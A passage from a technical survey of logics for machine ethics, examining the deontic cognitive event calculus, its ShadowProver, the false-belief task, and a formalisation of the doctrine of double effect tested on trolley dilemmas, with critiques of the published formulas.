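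The norm loses much of its meaning when implemented in software. A matrix of roles and rights can stop the doctor from sending the file to the sales agent. But if the doctor recommends doubling the premium and the sales agent works out why, the doctor has brought about the forbidden belief without sending the file. The formula covers this case, which the matrix misses. A program that only looks up rights also cannot prove that its norms are consistent. In one of the propositions defended with the thesis, Wiegel states that combined modal logics serve very well for specifying how an agent ought to behave, but are "of little use" for building an agent that behaves that way.

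Wiegel also considers whether to place a prohibition in such an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or pairs of these. The choice affects behaviour, because an agent with no desire to disclose the file might still disclose it as a means to something else, such as a quick sale. A filter on intentions would catch that plan, provided the program could recognise it as disclosure.

### Belief, desire and intention as sets of worlds

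Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a logic for belief-desire-intention agents in 1991 that extends the possible-worlds account of belief. At each moment, an agent has separate sets of worlds for its beliefs, desires and intentions. It intends that *p* if *p* is true at every world in its intention set. Each world is a branching tree of moments, so the logic can distinguish what will happen from what the agent could make happen.

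Having three sets partly solves the problem of side effects. A patient might intend to have a tooth out and believe that it will hurt. The pain occurs in all of her belief worlds but need not occur in all of her intention worlds, so she can intend the extraction without intending the pain. But the robot that intends a patient's recovery still intends her illness, since she has been ill in every world where she recovers.

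### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu keep the modal operators but do not use possible worlds to interpret them. Their deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC, extends the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events change things. RAIR Lab's *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus DCEC*, a page by Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, rejects treating "Ann believes that the door is shut" as one more changeable state. That would be the easiest way to add beliefs to the event calculus, but the page objects that the identity rule could then swap terms inside the belief, as in the knife example. It adds that more complex first-order encodings all seem to fail. This is too strong, because McCarthy's terms for concepts do block the swap, although they need many extra axioms.

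DCEC sorts its individuals as follows:

| Sort | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | People and machines | the robot |
| Action type | Kinds of act, whoever does them | sedating Ann |
| Event | Things that happen | a fire alarm |
| Action | Events that agents perform | the robot's sedating Ann |
| Moment | Times | noon |
| Fluent | States that can change | Ann's being asleep |

A function called "action" combines an agent with an action type to give an action. Two of the basic predicates are happens(*e*, *t*), which means that event *e* occurs at moment *t*, and Holds(*f*, *t*), which means that fluent *f* is true at moment *t*. The sorts rule out some mistakes when a formula is written, such as saying that Ann happens at noon, because Ann is not an event.

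On top of this first-order base, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord place operators that take formulas as arguments:

| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* perceives at *t* that φ |
| K(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows at *t* that φ |
| B(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes at *t* that φ |
| D(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *t*′)) | *a* desires at *t* that fluent *f* hold at *t*′ |
| I(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends at *t* that φ |
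| O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ) | given φ, *a* ought at *t* to bring about χ |
| S(*a*, *b*, *t*, φ) | *a* tells *b* at *t* that φ |
| C(*t*, φ) | it is common knowledge at *t* that φ |

The moment in each operator is the time of the attitude, and the content can be about a different time. A robot can believe at noon that Ann was asleep at ten. The distinction matters in ethics because blame depends on what someone believed when they acted.

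Most of these operators accept any formula as content, but desires must concern fluents, and the χ in an obligation must state that some action happens or does not happen. DCEC's formal definition therefore fits the view that duties attach to acts. Its designers depart from this restriction in their own trolley example, where the agent's obligation is that two people not die, which is a state of affairs.

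An obligation should also concern the agent's own action, and the agent has to recognise that action as its own. A robot may know that the robot with the lowest battery ought to recharge without knowing that it is that robot. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists beliefs about oneself as oneself among the things that a logic for ethics must express, but the prover it describes is for a smaller calculus that leaves out such beliefs.

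### Rules in place of worlds

The operators in DCEC get their meanings from rules of inference, an approach called proof-theoretic semantics. The usual example is "and". Somebody who knows that *p* and *q* together yield "*p* and *q*", and that "*p* and *q*" yields each of them, arguably knows all there is to know about the word. To turn an ordinary logic into a calculus like DCEC, RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* first adds operators for mental verbs, along with expressions for what can be proved from what, then removes the formal semantics, and finally adds inference rules for the new operators.

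These are the main rules of DCEC:

- **Closure.** If *a* knows some formulas at one time, and they prove φ, then *a* knows φ at that time and at all later times. Belief has the same rule.
- **Perception.** If *a* perceives that φ, *a* knows that φ.
- **Knowledge.** If *a* knows that φ, then φ is true and *a* believes it.
- **Common knowledge.** If φ is common knowledge, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
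- **Telling.** If *a* tells *b* that φ, then *b* believes that *a* believes φ.
- **Obligation.** If *a* believes φ, and *a* ought to bring about χ given φ, and *a* believes that this is so, then *a* intends χ.

The rule for telling is sensibly weak. When the robot tells the nurse that Ann refused her medicine, the nurse learns only that the robot believes this. She needs a further premise, that the robot is reliable, before she can believe it too.

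The perception rule is much stronger. In DCEC, an agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so its perception cannot be mistaken. An engineer who connected a faulty camera directly to the perception operator P could prove that an awake patient was asleep. In a smaller calculus from the same group, perception leads only to belief. Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024) later addressed unreliable perception directly in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*.

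The obligation rule describes an agent without weakness of will, which is what most people would want in a robot. But one of its premises is that the obligation really exists, and the agent can check this only against its own beliefs. The 2019 calculus drops that premise, so a robot that wrongly believes it ought to sedate Ann acquires the goal of sedating her. The rule also doesn't resolve dilemmas. RAIR Lab simulated one in which a robot ought to give health packs to injured soldiers but has only one pack for two of them. Under the obligation rule, the robot would intend to give the pack to each soldier. In the demonstration, it recognises the conflict and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. The rules above don't provide for this search or choice.

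Giving up possible worlds solves the problems they caused for intention. No rule in the published list extends an intention to its consequences, so a robot can intend a patient's recovery without intending her illness. But for the same reason, a robot that intends that neither of two people die does not automatically intend that the first not die. A designer has to decide which consequences of an intention the robot should also intend, and write rules for them.

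Belief gains much less, because the closure rule makes an agent believe everything that its beliefs prove, including everything provably equivalent to them. Rapaport objected to this weakness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that people do not believe everything their beliefs prove, but defend the rule as a model of organisations and other deliberate reasoners.

DCEC also lacks countermodels because it has no worlds. When a claim does not follow in a worlds-based logic, a program can often find a countermodel, which is a small set of worlds where the premises are true and the claim is false. When a DCEC prover finds no proof, the user may not know whether the claim fails to follow or the prover needs more time.

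### Where Sally will look

The best-known application of these calculi is the false-belief task from child psychology. Its standard version has five steps, which Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, numbers from zero:

0. Sally and Anne are in a room with a basket and a box. Sally is holding a marble.
1. Sally puts the marble in the basket.
2. Sally leaves.
3. Anne moves the marble to the box.
4. Sally comes back.

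The child must then say where Sally believes the marble is. Most children over four correctly say the basket. Younger children tend to say the box, where the marble really is.

Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008), in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, analysed the task in a forerunner of DCEC and implemented their system as an interactive theorem prover. The proof below uses the later rules of DCEC. "Put" stands for Sally's action at time 1, "basket" for the fluent that the marble is in the basket, and "box" for the fluent that it is in the box. In the event calculus, a fluent is "clipped" between two times if some event ends it between them.

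1. P(sally, 1, happens(put, 1)). Sally sees herself put the marble in the basket.
2. K(sally, 1, happens(put, 1)). From 1, by the perception rule.
3. B(sally, 4, happens(put, 1)). From 2, since knowledge lasts and brings belief with it.
4. B(sally, 4, initiates(put, basket, 1)). It is common knowledge that putting a marble in a basket makes it be there.
5. B(sally, 4, ¬clipped(1, basket, 4)). Sally believes that nothing has removed the marble since.
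6. B(sally, 4, Holds(basket, 4)). From 3, 4 and 5, by closure.

This settles what Sally believes. To pass the test, a robot that has watched the whole scene must go through the same steps within its own beliefs:

7. B(robot, 1, P(sally, 1, happens(put, 1))). The robot saw Sally watching what she did.
8. B(robot, 4, B(sally, 4, Holds(basket, 4))). From 7, by closure, since the calculus proves line 6 from line 1 and common knowledge.
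9. B(robot, 4, Holds(box, 4)). The robot saw Anne move the marble.

Lines 8 and 9 do not conflict, because "basket" in line 8 is inside Sally's belief as well as the robot's. A program that stored only facts about the marble could not represent line 8. A hospital robot needs the same kind of reasoning if a nurse leaves the room before the doctor changes a dose. It must infer that she still believes the old dose applies, or it will have no reason to warn her.

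Line 5 is the hard step, because nobody told Sally that the marble stayed where it was. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013), which proves the same result in a different modal logic, calls the missing premise a principle of inertia, meaning that a belief persists unless there is belief to the contrary. In DCEC, the event calculus supplies this premise by default, by assuming that only the recorded events occurred. For Sally, the record must include everything she believes about what happened. If she had watched through the keyhole as Anne moved the marble, a proof that used only Sally's first action would wrongly conclude that she still believed the marble was in the basket. The published closure rule has no condition to prevent this error.

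The published rules also include no way to give up a belief, which causes a problem when Sally looks in the basket. By the closure rule, she still believes everything she believed before, including that the marble was there when she came back. If she has watched the basket ever since and now finds it empty, her beliefs contradict one another, and closure then makes her believe every proposition.

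Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, offer a partial remedy by grading beliefs. They adapt five grades from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, from "acceptable" at 1, through "some presumption in favor", "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident", to "certain" at 5. Perception yields certainty, and a conclusion is only as strong as the weakest belief behind it. An agent can therefore believe something weakly and its negation more strongly. Where probabilities are available, they determine which beliefs are more reasonable. But it is hard to assign a probability to "I believe that Jack believes it", so in such cases the system compares how easy the two claims being compared are to prove. By default, an agent cannot combine beliefs more than two grades apart. This keeps guesses separate from certainties but also blocks harmless inferences. For example, a robot that is certain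 the ward is on fire and has some presumption that Ann is asleep cannot conclude that both are true.

More elaborate versions of the task nest beliefs further. If Sally secretly watches Anne move the marble, the question becomes where Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is. Bolander (2016) compared programs that can do such tasks. The 2008 system, which controlled an avatar in the virtual world Second Life, handled one level of belief attribution, while an earlier Prolog program called CRIBB handled two. *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* reports simulations for any number of levels, using the DCEC prover.

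However, Bolander formalises the same story in dynamic epistemic logic, in which events transform sets of possible worlds. When Anne moves the marble unseen, the actual world changes, but the marble stays in the basket in every world compatible with Sally's beliefs. Success at the task is therefore no evidence for proof-theoretic semantics over possible-worlds semantics.

### Shadowing

A prover for DCEC must do a lot of first-order reasoning, and fast first-order provers already exist. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe two ways of using them that they consider flawed. Treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate is fast but leads to the contradiction about the knife. Encoding all the rules of the calculus in first-order logic is accurate but can be very slow.

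Their own method, called shadowing, hides the modal formulas from the first-order prover. It repeats four steps:

1. Replace each modal formula with a propositional atom, a single letter with no internal structure. The same formula always gets the same atom.
2. Ask a first-order prover, in this case one called SNARK, whether the goal follows. If it does, stop.
3. Otherwise apply the modal rules to the original formulas, reason separately within each agent's beliefs, and add the results to the premises.
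4. If there is anything new, return to step 1. If not, report failure.

In the knife example, agent *a* is unaware that Moe owns the knife. Leaving out the times, the premises and their shadows are:

| Premise | Shadow |
|---|---|
| K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))) | *A* |
| ¬K(*a*, Killer(Moe)) | ¬*B* |
| Moe = owner(knife) | Moe = owner(knife) |

The old contradiction came from substituting "Moe" for "owner(knife)" in the first premise. The shadow *A* contains neither term, so SNARK has nothing to replace and finds no contradiction.

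The prover then applies the modal rules. Since whatever is known is true, the first premise yields Killer(owner(knife)). This is an ordinary first-order formula, so it keeps its structure in the next round, and SNARK can use the identity to derive Killer(Moe). This conclusion is correct, but *a* still does not know it, because *a*'s knowledge includes Killer(owner(knife)) and no information about Moe.

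If we add the premise that *a* knows that Moe owns the knife, the prover derives Killer(Moe) within *a*'s knowledge, so *a* knows that Moe is the killer. The shadow of that conclusion is *B*, which contradicts ¬*B*. This time the contradiction is correct, because the four premises cannot all be true of an agent whose knowledge is closed under proof.

Atoms also omit information that the prover needs. Suppose that for every patient *x*, the robot believes that *x* has eaten. If Ann is a patient, it should follow that the robot believes that Ann has eaten. But the atom that stands for "the robot believes that *x* has eaten" does not contain *x*, so a first-order prover cannot substitute Ann for *x*. The published algorithm is only a sketch, and a full prover would need an extra step for such cases. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues still listed proofs of soundness and completeness as future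 work.

The prover is fast on small problems. *Learning Ex Nihilo (2019)* uses it on a story in which a dinner guest, Robert, works out that his host is wealthy. One conclusion is that Robert believes that his host believes that Robert believes that the host is wealthy. The proofs took about 0.9 seconds. Govindarajulu and colleagues say that the prover cannot be compared directly with other modal provers, because no similar system reasons in DCEC.

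For logics with possible-worlds semantics, translation into classical logic is a serious alternative to provers built for modal logic. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics (2022)* compared the two approaches. The modal provers proved the most theorems in two thirds of the logics, but their lead was never more than 6.1%. Translation did better on average across the logics that both approaches could handle. Translating DCEC this way would first require giving its operators the possible-worlds semantics that its designers rejected.

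Two papers from 2026 still use possible worlds. *Obligation-Producing Actions (2026)* adds obligation to the situation calculus, a relative of the event calculus, through a first-order relation between situations and their acceptable alternatives. It also extends regression, a technique that turns a question about the situation after several actions into a question about the initial situation. If Ann promises to visit and then telephones, a program can work out whether she still ought to visit by reasoning backwards through the call and the promise. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL (2026)* defines first-order modal logic within higher-order logic, with proofs that the definitions are faithful to the original.

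### Nesting is not quantifying

ShadowProver, the program that carries out shadowing, is subtitled "A Fast and Exact Prover for Higher-order Modal Logic". DCEC is not higher-order in the stricter sense, because it is a sorted first-order modal logic. It can nest formulas inside operators to any depth, but it does not quantify over formulas.

Its inference rules partly make up for this. The obligation rule covers every φ and every χ, much as a quantifier would. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also allow anyone to add new constructs to the calculus, as long as they come with suitable rules. A designer could therefore add an operator for promising and a rule that people ought to do whatever they promise to do. If Ann promised to visit her mother, the robot could then derive that she ought to visit.

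But such a rule is part of the prover, not a formula of the language. The robot could follow the rule yet be unable to believe it or to represent the nurse's view that some promises do not bind. The rule also has to be applied to a particular promise, so the robot cannot use it when it has not overheard what Ann promised.

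## The doctrine of double effect as a test on an agent's intentions

DCEC's designers have developed the doctrine of double effect further than any other moral principle. The doctrine holds that causing harm as a side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a man was allowed to kill an attacker if he intended only to save his own life and used no more force than he needed. Modern discussions often compare a bomber who attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who kills the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. According to the doctrine, only the attack on the military target can be permissible.

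Catholic writers usually give four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be great enough to justify the harm.

The doctrine attracts programmers because it seems to match ordinary judgement. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which people's answers to moral dilemmas followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical outlook. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine explains such answers. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on trolley cases, eventually decided that a bystander should not even divert the trolley.

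### The formal conditions

In the formal version, Γ is a set of background axioms, including whatever is known about the agent's attitudes, and σ is a formula that describes the situation. Γ ⊢ φ means that Γ proves φ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it does not. A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good fluents and negative for bad ones. Suppose agent *a* performs an action of type α at time *t*. The action complies with the doctrine up to a time horizon *H* if it meets these conditions:

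- **F1.** The action is not forbidden. Γ ⊬ O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)).
- **F2.** The net utility exceeds a positive threshold γ. For each moment from *t* + 1 to *H*, add the utilities of the fluents that the action starts and subtract the utilities of those it ends. Γ must prove that the total is greater than γ.
- **F3a.** The agent intends at least one good effect. Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*g*, *y*)) for some good fluent *g* that the action starts, or Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, ¬Holds(*b*, *y*)) for some bad fluent *b* that it ends. The intended good must be enough to satisfy F2 without help from other good effects.
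- **F3b.** The agent intends no bad effect. Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*b*, *y*)) for every bad fluent *b* that the action starts, and Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, ¬Holds(*g*, *y*)) for every good fluent *g* that it ends.
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good one. Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(*b*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂)), where ▷ is a new operator, read "is a means to".

There is also an F5, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but the 2017 system ignores it.

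The published formula for F1 has one more negation sign than the version above: Γ ⊬ ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)). It requires that Γ fail to prove the action permissible, so a provably permissible action would fail and a forbidden one would normally pass. In the accompanying prose, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require that the action not be forbidden, which is plainly what they mean. Another possible repair, which is stricter, is to keep the extra negation and require Γ to prove the action permissible. On a ward with incomplete rules, F1 as given above lets a robot do anything the rules don't mention, while the stricter version requires it to prove that each action is allowed.

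None of the conditions compares the action with its alternatives, although traditional statements of the doctrine say that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. F1 to F4 would therefore permit a robot to send a trolley down a track with one person on it even if a third track were empty.

### Means and side effects

Neither the event calculus nor DCEC had a way to express that one effect is a means to another. The ▷ operator adds one through a kind of deletion test, which removes everything involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still comes about. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with a stone thrown at a window. If the stone is removed, the window does not break, so throwing the stone was a means to breaking it.

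More exactly, let Γ∖*f* be the formulas in Γ that contain none of the names in the fluent *f*. For two fluents that both hold, with *t*₁ earlier than *t*₂:

▷(Holds(*f*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂)) if and only if Γ∖*f* ⊢ ¬Holds(*g*, *t*₂)

Three similar definitions cover effects that consist in a fluent's not holding.

The published formula is reversed here too. It defines ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) as Γ∖*f*, the formulas that do not contain the names in *f*, but then applies the test to Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)), which leaves only the formulas that do contain them. Taken literally, the test would keep the statements about the stone and discard everything else. The prose again describes the sensible version.

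Deletion by name works only if each thing has a single name. In the knife example, deleting "Moe" would leave formulas about "owner(knife)" untouched. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore offer a second version that also deletes any term that Γ proves equal to one of the names.

### The switch and the push

The conditions were tested on two cases from Hauser's study. In both, a trolley is rolling along track 1 towards two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill P3. In the push case there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which will stop the trolley and kill P3. Many people approve of switching and disapprove of pushing.

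Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Either action leaves one person dead instead of two, so the net utility is −1 − (−2) = 1 for each moment after all the deaths would have occurred. This satisfies F2 if preventing a death counts as ending one. Read literally, however, the formula counts only fluents that the action starts or ends, and P1 and P2 are not yet dead when the agent acts, so the total would be negative. The software simulates each case with and without the action, so it can make the comparison that the formula omits.

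F4 separates the cases. The bad effect is that P3 is dead, so the test deletes every formula that mentions P3:

- **Switch.** The action is written switch(trolley, track1, track2), which does not mention P3. It survives the deletion, the trolley still goes down track 2, and P1 and P2 still live. P3's death is a side effect.
- **Push.** The action is written push(P3, track1, 3), so it disappears along with P3. The trolley rolls on and kills P1 and P2. P3's death counts as a means to saving them.

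| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | Holds | Fails |

ShadowProver took 0.57 seconds to verify F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together.

A defender of the push might object that it does not use P3's death, because P3's body stops the trolley and the agent would be delighted if P3 survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged. The ▷ operator avoids this problem by deleting the person instead of the death. This is close to a proposal by Warren Quinn, who thought the important question was whether the agent deliberately involves the victim to further a purpose.

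But deleting the person is a crude test when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a robot gives Ann a drug that relieves her pain and makes her nauseous. Deleting every formula about Ann deletes the treatment, so her relief no longer follows, and by default in the event calculus it does not occur. Her nausea therefore counts as a means to her relief, and the drug fails F4. Almost any medicine with a side effect would fail too, which is a problem because doctors use the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition becomes unintuitive when the two effects have objects in common, and call it a first cut.

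### When intention matters

The agent's intention comes from an obligation. Let *S* be the formula that P1 is never dead and P2 is never dead.

1. K(*a*, now, σ). The agent knows that it is in the trolley situation.
2. B(*a*, now, σ). From 1, since knowledge brings belief.
3. O(*a*, now, σ, *S*). In this situation, the agent ought to see that neither P1 nor P2 dies.
4. B(*a*, now, O(*a*, now, σ, *S*)). The agent believes that it has this obligation.
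5. I(*a*, now, *S*). From 2, 3 and 4, by the obligation rule.

Lines 3 and 4 are premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to work out its obligation from something more basic, but they point out that the people in the experiments were also told to save the pair.

The same five lines apply to both cases, and none of them mentions P3. An intention that P3 die therefore cannot be derived from Γ, so F3b holds for the push as well as the switch, and the intention operator does not distinguish the two cases.

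This is surprising, because most people would say that the pusher intends at least that P3 be on the track. People normally intend the means they choose to reach a goal, but DCEC has no rule to that effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of an agent's own model of causes and effects, and it counts instrumental goals as intended. With a rule like that, the pusher would intend that P3 be on the track, and the designer would have to decide whether this amounts to intending P3's death.

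The missing rule is also a problem for the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed. It allows an agent to save people by means of a harm as long as the agent does not intend the harm. The usual example is a side track that loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still reach the two people if it did not hit P3 on the way. Many people still think switching is permissible, but F4 forbids it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their conditions include the doctrine of triple effect as a weaker version, presumably the one without F4. But that version also permits the push, which meets all the other conditions. Their short summary of double effect in *Strength Factors* leaves out the means condition, so it would permit the push too.

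For intention to be decisive, two agents must do the same thing with the same results and differ only in what they intend. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe such a pair, though they did not simulate it. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can. For that car, Γ proves I(*a*, *t*, Holds(dead(dog), *y*)), which violates F3b, while the other car complies.

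It is less clear what the dog-hating car should have done, since hitting the human would have failed F2 and so neither option was permissible. The verdict is more useful to an inspector deciding whether to keep the car on the road than to the car itself. It also depends on how the action is described. "Swerve left" is still possible when the test deletes the dog, but "hit the dog" is not. Under the second description, the dog's death counts as a means to saving the human, so both cars fail F4.

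### The same cases in logic programs

Two groups had already implemented the doctrine as logic programs. Pereira and Saptawijaya use a counterfactual to test whether a death was the means of saving others, asking whether the others would still have been saved if the one person had not died. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia trace causes through a simplified event calculus, without counterfactuals.

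Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that both systems are extensional, so they risk contradictions like the one about the knife once they have to represent what people know or intend. They also find Pereira and Saptawijaya's propositional programs too inexpressive, because formalizing the doctrine requires quantifying over effects and their utilities. The first objection is fair for a program that must reason about other minds, but it has little force for the switch and the push. F4 alone decides those cases, and it contains no operator for knowledge, intention or obligation, so a logic program needs only a good account of causation to reach the same verdicts.

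Other systems represent intention without an intensional operator. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built HERA, a software library that checks double effect and other principles, such as utilitarianism, against causal models of a situation. Their robot, IMMANUEL, uses it to explain ethical decisions to people. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a reimplementation called Juno and applies it to a smart home that would not evacuate. Juno's version of the doctrine treats intention as a relation between actions and consequences, essentially a list of what each action is meant to achieve. This list can distinguish the two cars by recording that both swerve to save the human but one also swerves to kill the dog.

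Someone has to write this list, and people are not neutral judges of intention. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. It is more tempting to say that he intended the worker's death than to say the same of someone who diverts the trolley to save five people. A designer who fills in the list by intuition may therefore be basing it on the moral verdict it is supposed to support.

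### Knowing that an act is sanctioned

A program can check each of F1 to F4 with DCEC's rules, but the doctrine as a whole is not a formula of DCEC, because its definition refers to what Γ proves and DCEC cannot express that. DCEC therefore cannot state that the nurse knows that the doctor knows that the robot's act is sanctioned. The robot may also do something sanctioned without knowing that it is sanctioned. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that it would be trivial to add a symbol for the doctrine but hard to work out how the symbol should behave inside "knows".

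The other limit is that the logic cannot express whether an agent complies in every situation, because it lacks a quantifier over formulas. It can express whether an agent always complies in a given situation by quantifying over action types and moments. The published statements of both questions also need a clause restricting the test to actions the agent performs. Without it, they require every type of action to pass, including murders the agent never commits.

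Higher-order logic can express both things directly. Let "Sanctioned" take a situation, an agent, a type of action and a moment, and return a proposition. The situation σ is now itself a proposition, of type *w* → *o*. With *v* as the actual world, the nurse's knowledge is

Knows nurse *t* (Knows doctor *t* (Sanctioned σ robot sedate *t*)) *v*

and compliance in every situation is

∀*u* ∀σ ∀α ∀*t* (σ *u* ∧ Does robot α *t* *u* → Sanctioned σ robot α *t* *u*)

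which means that in any possible world *u* and any situation that obtains there, whatever the robot does is sanctioned.

"Sanctioned" still needs a definition. Most of the conditions carry over if they refer to what is true instead of what Γ proves. F3b, for instance, becomes the condition that the robot does not intend the harm. F4 is harder to carry over because its test deletes the formulas that mention P3, and a set of worlds contains no names. The designer would have to either replace ▷ with a relation of causation or a counterfactual, or use a deep embedding, which represents formulas inside HOL as pieces of syntax so that a program can inspect the names they contain.

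A designer who wanted to keep the original definition would need a predicate for "Γ proves", and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that such predicates require care. A designer who wants the robot to act on its own proofs would naturally add the principle that whatever Γ proves is true. If Γ contains enough arithmetic, adding this principle leads to the contradiction in Montague's theorem.

F3b has a subtler problem, because it requires Γ not to prove that the agent intends harm. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that Γ fails to prove something also shows that Γ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If "proves" has its ordinary meaning, a robot that reasons from Γ can therefore never establish that its own act satisfies F3b, though an outside inspector with a stronger theory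 could. Defining F3b by truth removes this obstacle, but the robot then needs positive grounds for concluding that it does not intend the harm, whereas the original F3b requires only that Γ not prove that it does.

### Reading a system's intentions

This is also a problem for inspectors, since any system whose intentions nobody has recorded passes F3b. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore impose what they call a gray box requirement. Inspectors cannot verify a black box, which takes in percepts and puts out actions. It could state its intentions in words, but they would have to trust the statement. A white box reveals everything the system believes and intends. A gray box need only reveal, at any time, what the system does and does not intend and which actions are forbidden to it.

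Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that an inspector cannot always work out a system's intentions from its utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few rational people intend to win it, because they know that it is out of reach. The example shows that utility alone does not determine what someone intends. Utilities and beliefs together might still determine it, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves think that perceived probability of success plays a part. The definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* makes intention depend on beliefs in this way. On that definition, a robot surgeon that operates to save a patient does not intend her death, even if the surgery kills her.

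It is hard to accept that the two cars have the same utility function but different intentions, which is supposed to make them a stronger example. A car that has learned to like killing dogs would normally assign a higher utility to dead dogs. Even if the cars share the function μ that the inspector uses in F2, they may not share the values that drive their behaviour.

A classical planner in the style of STRIPS, an early planning program, meets the requirement easily because it receives an explicit goal, so its intention is known. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a simpler test of means for such planners: one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action that comes earlier in the plan than the one producing the other effect. This test is too broad, since an early step may have nothing to do with a later one. Systems that only maximise a reward are harder to test, because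 their states would have to be broken into components to tell good effects from bad, and a designer would have to specify goal states to serve as intentions.

Machine-learned agents rarely come with such goals. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intentions are easy to determine in belief-desire-intention agents, which reason from them explicitly, but that learned agents plan implicitly. It proposes an "intention quotient", which compares how likely the agent makes an outcome with the lowest and highest likelihoods it could have achieved. The quotient would not distinguish the two cars when each must hit the dog or the human, because both make the dog's death as likely as they can. To distinguish them, an inspector would have to see how each car behaves when a dog is near an otherwise clear road.

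### Later versions

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) formalises F5 in two parts. The first is that the agent desires to be in a different situation that offers a permissible action with no bad effects. The second is that the agent believes it would not perform the present action in such a situation. The prover derived the desire in about 0.78 seconds and the belief in 8.4 seconds. The calculus now treats situations as individuals with their own sort, so it can quantify over them without quantifying over formulas. This is McCarthy's strategy, and it has the same drawback, which is that axioms must state which actions each situation allows.

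The new rule for counterfactuals is very permissive. "If φ had been so, ψ would have been so" follows from Γ if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. Suppose the robot knows four things: Ann did not receive penicillin, she is allergic to it, allergic people who receive it fall ill, and she is well. From the second and third, the robot can prove that she would have fallen ill if she had received penicillin. But the fact that she is well is, by itself, also consistent with her receiving it, so the robot can also prove that she would have been well. A usable version of the rule would have to specify which facts to keep, and philosophers have worked on that question for decades.

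The 2017 conditions also could not handle uncertainty. The graded beliefs of *Strength Factors* might fix this, but nobody has yet combined them with all the conditions. Govindarajulu and colleagues separately changed the conditions to allow for self-sacrifice. In their version, the agent only has to believe that the action is not forbidden and that it does enough good. It may also use harm as a means if it knows that the harm falls only on itself. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others can satisfy these conditions, but somebody who pushes him onto it cannot.

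*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) uses the same calculus for a theory in which agents become good by imitating people they admire. A learner admires an action if it believes that the action has positive total utility and no bad effects. After admiring enough of one person's actions, the learner treats that person as an exemplar, observes what they do in various situations, and generalises. From "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill loves Jim" it can form the pattern *P*(Jill, *x*), where *P* stands for any relation, so the learning method uses a higher-order variable even though the calculus lacks higher-order quantifiers. However, this definition of admiration fits badly with double effect. Switching the trolley kills P3, which is a bad effect, so the learner could never admire anyone for doing it.

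## Logics of obligation and belief embedded in higher-order logic

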